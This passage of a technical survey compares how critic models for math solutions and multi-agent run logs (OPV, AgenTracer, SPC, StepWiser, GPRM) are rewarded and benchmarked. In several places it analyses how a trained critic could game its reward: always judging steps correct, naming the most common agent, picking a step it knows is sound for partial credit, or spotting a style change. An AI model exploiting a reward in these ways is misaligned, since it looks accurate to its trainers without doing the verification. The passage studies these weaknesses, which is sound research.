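| Verdict only | 91.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

The starting model already scored above 90 on verdicts, which left little room for improvement. The team attributes this to the solutions, which come from models without long reasoning and contain more elementary mistakes than those in OPV-Bench.

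OPV nearly matches gpt-oss-120b on the verdict but trails it by 3.5 points on identifying the exact erroneous step. Hedging and the labelling rules could both contribute to this gap. OPV's experts ignored repairable flaws, so a critic trained on their labels may name a later step than ProcessBench's annotators did. ProcessBench results for the version without reinforcement learning might have helped separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

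ProcessBench's own formula, applied to each subset and averaged, gives about 81.4 for the starting model and 83.5 for OPV. OPV scores well above DeepCritic's 66.3, but so does its starting model, and both of their scores use eight votes while DeepCritic's uses one. OPV's gain also came with more false alarms. On the Omni-MATH subset, the share of error-free solutions that the critic flagged rose from 3% to 17%.

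### AgenTracer and the Gaussian alternative

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used distance credit to train a critic of multi-agent systems, in which several language models take turns on a shared task. The critic reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have made the run succeed. This differs from the first error in a mathematical solution, because a run can recover from an early mistake.

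The team produced about 2,500 labelled runs in two ways. For failed runs, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a correction to one step at a time, starting from the first, and the system replayed the rest of the run after each correction until one led to success. For successful runs, the same model inserted a fault at a chosen step, and the team kept the run if it then failed.

The critic started from Qwen3-8B and trained with GRPO without a KL penalty. An answer in the required format earns

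$$R = 0.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{2w^2}\right)+0.5\,\mathbb{I}[\text{right agent}]$$

where w is the width of the Gaussian curve, set to 1. An answer in any other format earns 0. Every training run has failed, so the critic never has to consider "no error" and the class mix does not matter. It can still be lazy by always naming whichever agent is most often at fault, which earns half the reward each time it is right.

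A Gaussian is flat near its peak and then falls steeply, unlike exponential decay:

| Steps away | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | Gaussian, width 1 | Gaussian, width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Because the credit curve is flat near its peak, naming a step that is certainly sound can earn the most credit on average. Suppose steps 2 and 4 are equally likely to be the erroneous step and step 3 is certainly sound. With a width of 2, naming step 2 or step 4 earns an average step credit of 0.80, while naming step 3 earns 0.88. Naming step 3 also earns more at AgenTracer's width of 1, by 0.61 to 0.57, but that advantage disappears if either candidate has a probability above about 54% or if the candidates are three or more steps apart. At a width of 2, the more likely candidate is the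 better answer only if its probability is above 70%.

The agent reward does not prevent this, because the formula scores the agent and the step separately. If one agent took steps 2 and 4 and another took step 3, the critic could name the first agent and step 3, even though the second agent took that step.

Zhang and colleagues argue that partial credit makes the reward smoother and stabilises training. With a width of 1, an answer three steps off gets almost no credit for its location, but GRPO can magnify even that small amount, just as it magnifies small differences in text overlap. If all eight answers name the right agent, but seven are ten steps off and one is three steps off, the nearer answer gets the same advantage as if it alone had found the exact step.

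The AgenTracer critic was tested on Who&When, a set of human-labelled failures. Without access to the correct answer, it identified the exact erroneous step in 20.7% of the hand-crafted cases and 37.3% of the automated ones, compared with 3.5% and 5.6% for Qwen3-8B and 19.0% and 38.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The hand-crafted percentages are consistent with a set of 58 runs, so AgenTracer may have beaten Claude by only one run on those cases.

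Zhang and colleagues did not compare the Gaussian with an exact-match reward, and they report only exact accuracy for steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark for the same task, also counts answers within a fixed distance of the true step. Scoring AgenTracer both ways would show whether it often picks a step near the decisive error. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that its own method, which picks the step with the lowest reward score, rivals AgenTracer on the hand-crafted cases in Who&When without special training for the task.

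## SPC, StepWiser and GPRM: reward for each step judged

OPV and AgenTracer give a critic one reward for its answer about a whole solution or run. A trainer can instead show the critic one step at a time, ask whether that step is right, and reward each judgement. The first-error index is then the number of the first step the critic judges wrong, or −1 if it judges every step right.

Each step is judged either correct or incorrect, so this reward works like the verdict reward, applied to steps instead of solutions. The neutral class mix is again an even split, but the classes are usually much less balanced among steps than among solutions.

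### Thirteen right steps for every wrong one

Suppose half the solutions have ten steps and no errors, while the other half have their first error at step 4, where the labels stop. One solution of each kind gives 14 steps to judge, and 13 of them are correct. A critic that judges every step correct earns 13/14, or 93%, of the available reward but misses every error.

Small error rates also add up over a solution. Let f be the chance that the critic flags a right step and d the chance that it flags a wrong one. If its mistakes are independent, its accuracies on a clean solution of L steps and on a solution whose first error is at step k are

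$$a_c=(1-f)^L, \qquad a_e=(1-f)^{k-1}\,d$$

With a 3% false-alarm rate per step, only 74% of clean ten-step solutions go unflagged. Raising that to 90% would require a rate of about 1%. If the critic also catches 80% of wrong steps, it identifies the exact step in 73% of erroneous solutions where three correct steps precede the error, because it must accept those steps first. This critic judges 96% of all steps correctly but has an F1 of only 73. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, since one unusual notation can trigger several in the same solution, so more clean solutions would go unflagged.

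The obvious remedy is to discard right steps until the classes match, so that always answering "right" or always answering "wrong" scores only 50%. However, this causes more false alarms. A critic trained on the balanced set should flag any step that looks more likely wrong than right in that set, which corresponds to only a 1 in 14 (7%) chance of being wrong in the original data.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Each step has a suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for right steps and 3 for wrong ones. The critic flags steps that score above the cut-off that maximises its average reward on the training mix. The table shows the results of applying both cut-offs to the original solutions.

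| Training mix | Right steps flagged | Wrong steps flagged | Clean solutions approved | Errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6.7% | 93% | 50% | 76% | 60 |
| Original, 13 to 1 | 0.9% | 74% | 91% | 72% | 80 |

The original mix produces the better critic here if training reaches the best cut-off. But a real critic might stop flagging errors altogether before then. A trainer could balance the data to prevent this and then, when the critic is in use, require more judgements to agree before it reports an error, as with Mirror-Critique.

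### SPC: planted errors as labels

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic), a 2025 paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, uses a model to write wrong steps. It trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step to contain a subtle error. The other, the critic, reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step. In the paper's example, a solution converts the binary number 1011001 to 1121 in base 4. The generator changes this to 11121, and the critic notices the extra digit.

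Both models first learn from examples based on PRM800K. For the generator, GPT-4 described how to turn a correct step into the incorrect one that human labellers had found at the same point, using one of five error types such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. For the critic, a small reasoning model wrote long critiques, GPT-4 shortened them, and the team kept those that agreed with the human labels. Only the later self-play rounds need no manual step labels, although the paper presents its method as removing the need for them.

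To confirm a planted error, the team has the model that wrote the solution continue it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair counts only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do.

This comparison guards against a weakness in DeepCritic's Monte Carlo labels, which can mark a valid step as wrong because the work after it is hard. Here, the solver usually completes the same remaining work from the original step. The test can still mark a valid altered step as an error if that step leads the solver to a much harder route. It also discards every planted error from which the solver recovers even once, so the critic isn't trained on mistakes that a solver tends to correct.

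The rewards are +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it:

| Step | Critic's judgement | Generator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, fails the confirmation test | None requested | −1 | None |
| Altered, confirmed as an error | "Wrong" | −1 | +1 |
| Altered, confirmed as an error | "Right" | +1 | −1 |
| Unaltered right step | "Right" | None | +1 |
| Unaltered right step | "Wrong" | None | −1 |

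A critic that calls every step wrong would beat the generator every time, so the team also gives it unaltered steps. The generator could fool the critic by making a harmless change, but the confirmation test prevents this. When the generator's training included failed attempts, 25.4% of its altered steps derailed the solver, compared with 12.1% when those attempts were left out.

### The mix of steps and judgements

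In the longer version of the paper, *SPC* (2025), the critic's supervised set has 9,400 correct steps and 12,400 incorrect ones. The first reinforcement learning round uses 6,400 critiques and the second adds 6,800, each split evenly between the critic's correct and incorrect judgements.

Having equal numbers of correct and mistaken judgements simplifies the update, which subtracts the average reward of all samples as a baseline. With as many +1 rewards as −1, that average is zero, so each correct judgement has an advantage of +1 and each mistaken one −1, before a KL penalty. But this doesn't ensure equal numbers of correct and erroneous steps. If most of the 6,400 critiques concerned planted errors, most of the correct critiques would be ones that labelled a step wrong, and the critic would drift towards flagging steps as errors.

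Chen and colleagues also pair a correct judgement with a mistaken one of the same step, drawn from the critic's four judgements of each planted error. Pairing holds difficulty fixed, so the training signal depends on what the critic wrote about the step. Without pairing, accuracy after the first round was 75.0% instead of 76.8%.

### Results of self-play

The tests use single steps, half of them right and half wrong. DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models, a style the critic had not seen in training. All figures are percentages.

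| Critic | ProcessBench steps judged correctly | PRM800K: right accepted | PRM800K: wrong flagged | DeltaBench: right accepted | DeltaBench: wrong flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.8 | 24.1 | 81.6 | 21.8 | 74.7 |
| Supervised only | 70.8 | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| After round 1 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| After round 2 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

Supervised training raised ProcessBench accuracy by 8.0 points to 70.8%, and self-play raised it another 6.9 points to 77.7%. The first round of self-play affected the critic differently on different kinds of text, making it more likely to flag steps on PRM800K but less likely to on DeltaBench. After the second round, the critic was well balanced between flagging and accepting steps on PRM800K but still missed nearly half the errors in DeltaBench.

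The 77.7% is not comparable to ProcessBench F1 scores. If a critic judged both correct and incorrect steps with 77.7% accuracy, and its mistakes were independent, it would approve only 8% of error-free ten-step solutions and locate 36% of first errors that occur at step 4, for an F1 of about 13. Chen and colleagues chose to judge single steps because they want the critic to stop a solver as soon as it goes wrong, which does not require a finished solution.

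Some of the test labels may also be wrong. The paper describes taking one right step from each correct solution, 1,700 in total, but ProcessBench has only 1,179 solutions without errors. It has 1,700 solutions with a right final answer. If the steps came from those, a few of the steps labeled right are wrong or depend on earlier errors.

The choice of opponent had the largest effect in the ablations. In round 2, the team first matched the improved generator against the improved critic. The generator won only 13.2% of those games, and accuracy fell to 72.0%. Against the original critic, the generator won 32.5% of games, and retraining that critic on data from both rounds gave the final accuracy of 77.7%.

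Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting and compare the first match to playing chess against a much weaker opponent, which teaches little. A one-sided match also leaves fewer steps from which to build a pair of one correct and one incorrect judgement. If the critic had the same 13.2% chance of missing each planted error, four judgements would include both a success and a failure for 43% of steps, compared with 78% at a miss rate of 32.5%. Real steps vary in difficulty, so both shares would be lower in practice.

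The generator also improved. At the start, 21.5% of its altered steps derailed a Qwen2.5-7B solver, and 20.6% of those fooled the original critic. By the end, these figures were 33.6% and 30.3%, so the share of altered steps that did both rose from about 4% to 10%.

### StepWiser: labels from the change in success rate

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sample continuations to label steps that occur naturally in solvers' solutions. Their critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, then writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". A judgement gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. They train the critic using GRPO, with four judgements of each step.

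StepWiser first taught the solver to divide its own work into "chunks" that each serve one purpose, because splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that explains it. For the 7B solver, this cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without lowering accuracy. Having fewer steps reduces both the number of labels needed and the chance of a false alarm. If each step had a 3% chance of a false alarm, 81% of correct solutions with 6.8 steps would pass, compared with 74% at 9.9. ProcessBench solutions come already divided, so the reduction in false alarms from having fewer steps does not appear in the benchmark scores.

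For each chunk the solver writes 16 continuations, and Q is the share that reach the right answer. The team tried three ways of turning Q into a label:

- **Absolute.** The chunk is right if Q is above zero.
- **Ratio.** The chunk is right if Q divided by its value after the previous chunk exceeds a threshold, set to 0.7 for the 7B model.
- **Effective.** The chunk is right if Q plus a weighted change in success is above zero. The change is in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − Q)⁴, and its weight for the 7B model is 0.8.

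An invented solution shows how far the rules can disagree. The solver succeeds in 12 of 16 attempts from the bare problem.

| Chunk | Successes after it | Absolute | Ratio | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Right | Right (1.00) | Right (0.75) |
| 2 | 6 | Right | Wrong (0.50) | Right (0.26) |
| 3 | 1 | Right | Wrong (0.17) | Wrong (−0.43) |
| 4 | 1 | Right | Right (1.00) | Right (0.06) |

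The absolute rule marks no error, while the first error is at chunk 2 under the ratio rule and at chunk 3 under the effective rule. The absolute rule approves a chunk that has ruined the solution if even one continuation succeeds by luck. The ratio rule can reject a harmless chunk by chance. If the chunk leaves the true success rate at 50%, sampling error alone will push the measured ratio to 0.7 or below about 17% of the time.

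Despite this noise, the two relative rules worked much better for the 7B critic, with an average ProcessBench F1 of 60.5 for ratio labels and 61.9 for effective labels, compared with 53.8 for absolute labels. With a 1.5B critic, all three rules scored between 34.8 and 36.2. Labeling also takes a lot of compute. Sampling the continuations for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, nearly three times as long as the reinforcement learning.

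### What happened without balancing

Because the solver continues from every chunk, including those after an error, StepWiser's labels are less imbalanced than 13 to 1. For the 1.5B solver, 70.2% of the absolute labels and 56.5% of the ratio labels were "right". In early experiments the critic still drifted towards answering "right" in most cases, so Xiong and colleagues removed examples from the larger class until both classes were the same size.

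They then trained the 7B critic without this step. Average F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9 with ratio labels, from 61.9 to 49.4 with effective labels and from 53.8 to 40.0 with absolute labels. The next table gives the accuracies for the ratio labels, in percent.

| Subset | Wrong answer, balanced | Wrong answer, unbalanced | Right answer, balanced | Right answer, unbalanced | Right answer, never flagging (calculated) |
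|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5 | 42.5 | 80.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 41.6 | 72.6 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4 | 29.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 48.2 |

The headings refer to final answers because the team appears to have divided the benchmark by final answer, whereas the standard score separates clean solutions from erroneous ones. The percentages suggest this, since those for GSM8K all fit 200 solutions per class and those for the other subsets fit 500. Under this division, solutions with a right answer but a wrong step fall into the "right answer" columns. If the critic has to match the step label on those too, never flagging an error would earn the scores in the last column. The unbalanced critic comes within two points of those scores on every subset, so it probably raised very few false alarms but missed most errors. The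 division also makes StepWiser's F1 scores not strictly comparable with those of other critics, and probably lowers them on the harder subsets.

This is better evidence for balancing than Mirror-Critique's single run or CoVerRL's confounded baseline, because the same change hurt under all three labelling rules. The size of the effect is harder to explain, because Xiong and colleagues give the class mix only for the 1.5B solver, and a mix of 56.5% would hardly change the best cut-off for a critic that maximises its reward. The 7B solver succeeds more often and had a lower ratio threshold, which should both produce more "right" labels, so its data was probably more uneven. The team also reports that online training increased the critic's bias towards "right" verdicts until the run became unstable.

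Removing the written analysis produced the same average of 47.9. The paper attributes this to worse judgement on both right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, unlike the bias caused by unbalanced data. In its figures, however, the loss is almost entirely on wrong-answer solutions, where accuracy fell by 9 to 25 points. Accuracy on right-answer solutions rose by 2.5 points on GSM8K and fell by no more than 4.6 elsewhere.

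With only two possible judgements, the 7B critic also soon tended to give the same one in all four attempts at a step. Attempts with identical rewards provide no learning signal, and learning stalled after about 200 updates. The team raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, which lets an unlikely judgement gain probability faster, and the reward then rose further.

### GPRM: judging a step by what follows

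SPC and StepWiser judge a step without seeing the rest of the solution. GPRM, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from AgenTracer's), shows the critic the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. For each step, the critic writes four checks: whether the step agrees with earlier work, whether later steps use it soundly, whether it serves the problem, and whether it is valid in itself. The critic then marks the step correct or incorrect.

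Seeing the ending helps an unsure critic. The earlier example critic gave a solution a 30% chance of having no errors, and chances of 20%, 25% and 25% that the first error was at step 1, 2 or 3. Judging in order, it gives step 1 a 20% chance of being wrong. If step 1 is right, the chance for step 2 is 31%, and if both are right, the chance for step 3 is 45%. None of these exceeds 50%, so the critic accepts all three steps even though an error is 70% likely. If it knows from the final answer that some step must be wrong, the three chances become 29%, 50% and 100%, and it can no longer accept all three steps.

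Seeing the later steps also lets the critic accept an exploratory step that the solution later corrects, which partly addresses Gan and colleagues' objection to first-error labels. But a critic that sees the final answer can solve the problem itself and judge the solution by whether the two answers match. RefCritic's reward also allows this shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues also built their supervised data from planted errors. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model inserted 80,000 errors into solutions, carried their effects through the later steps and wrote the analyses. If an analysis disagreed with the intended label, the team asked for a correction. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not test whether the change made a solver fail, so a harmless change could still be labeled "incorrect" and given an invented explanation.

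For reinforcement learning, they took 10,000 difficult PRM800K solutions, favouring long ones with late errors. PRM800K solutions stop at the first error, so the large model wrote endings for them, and the team kept only endings with a wrong final answer. This may have accidentally revealed where the error was, because a different author takes over immediately after the wrong step. A critic could learn to detect the change in style, which would earn reward in training but wouldn't help on ProcessBench, where a single model writes each solution.

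The supervised critic then judged every step eight times, and the team kept the roughly 20,000 steps it misjudged at least once. The paper does not give the ratio of right to wrong steps in this set, but the filter should make it less uneven. If the critic accepted 97% of right steps and caught 40% of wrong ones, it would misjudge 22% of the right steps and nearly all the wrong ones at least once in eight tries, which would turn a ratio of 13 to 1 into about 3 to 1.

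The critic judges each step eight times, and each judgement earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The paper calls its algorithm GRPO but, like Dr. GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, so a class weight would have worked.

### GPRM's results on each class

The paper's results list accuracy on erroneous solutions first, then accuracy on clean ones, then F1, an order that recomputing the F1 scores confirms.

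| Subset | 4B supervised: erroneous | 4B supervised: clean | 4B after RL: erroneous | 4B after RL: clean | 14B after RL: erroneous | 14B after RL: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.5 | 92.1 | 61.3 | 92.0 | 62.3 | 93.4 |
| MATH | 68.4 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 86.8 | 72.2 | 88.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.0 | 73.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 67.3 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 78.3 |

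Average F1 is 72.3 for the supervised 4B model, 74.3 after reinforcement learning and 75.8 for the 14B model. Reinforcement learning adds only 2.0 points, and its largest effect is fewer false alarms on Omni-MATH.

Accuracy on clean solutions falls on the harder subsets, as expected if false alarms accumulate over longer solutions. For example, a critic that approves 92% of clean five-step solutions would have a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per step, and one that approves 81% of clean ten-step solutions would have a rate of 2.1%. Similar false-alarm rates per step can therefore produce an 11-point difference in accuracy on whole solutions.

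The paper claims a 5.4-point lead over strong baselines, which is the gap between the 14B model and the critic R-PRM-7B-DPO. Another critic in the same comparison, GenPRM-7B, scores 74.3, the same as the 4B model and 1.5 points below the 14B model.

Removing inputs from the supervised 4B critic had much larger effects than reinforcement learning:

| Input to the critic | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 72.3 |
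| No earlier verdicts | 61.1 |
| No later steps | 56.3 |
| Neither | 57.0 |

The later steps clearly matter, but the effect of the earlier verdicts is puzzling. Until the critic flags a step, every verdict in its history is "correct", so the verdicts cannot help it tell one solution from another. They may still lead it to take earlier results as given and look only for new mistakes. Without the later steps, adding the verdicts did not help. If the team removed these inputs only at test time, the unfamiliar prompt may also explain part of each drop.

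### Compared with one reward for the whole answer

Step rewards assign credit more precisely than exact match. Under exact match, a critic that correctly accepts steps 1 to 3 but misses the error at step 4 earns 0, and that reward applies to every token of its critique. With step rewards, it earns 1 for each of the first three judgements and 0 for the fourth. However, the extra signal comes mostly from correct steps, so in the 13-to-1 example a critic that accepts every step without checking it earns nearly all of the reward.

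Xiong and colleagues conclude that critics learn far more from step labels than from final answers, because their 7B critic scores 61.9 and *RL Tango*'s scores 43.9. Fan and colleagues' results weaken that conclusion, since their 4B critic scored 77.7 when rewarded only for its verdict on the final answer. That critic started from a newer model, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward. GPRM's 4B critic also started from a Qwen3 4B instruct model, and it scored 74.3 with far more labelled data. This suggests that step rewards are not necessary for locating errors well.

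The clearest advantage of SPC and StepWiser is that they can judge a solution while the solver is still writing it. In both papers, the solver rewrote a rejected step up to five times. With StepWiser's ratio labels, the 7B solver's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. With SPC's critic, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 87.7% to 92.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the latter's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

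False alarms do less harm in guided writing. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per step, the solver needlessly rewrites about 0.3 steps in a ten-step solution and then continues, whereas a false alarm in a finished solution makes the first-error index wrong. The low threshold for flagging that balanced training produces therefore suits guided writing better than ProcessBench.

GPRM loses part of this advantage because it needs the later steps to judge the current one. In a search that compares eight candidates for each step, the solver has to finish all eight solutions first. Zhang and colleagues found that search with GPRM used 72% more tokens than with the same critic without the later steps, but raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0% on six sets of mathematical problems. On finished solutions, where the later steps already exist, token use increased by about 10%.
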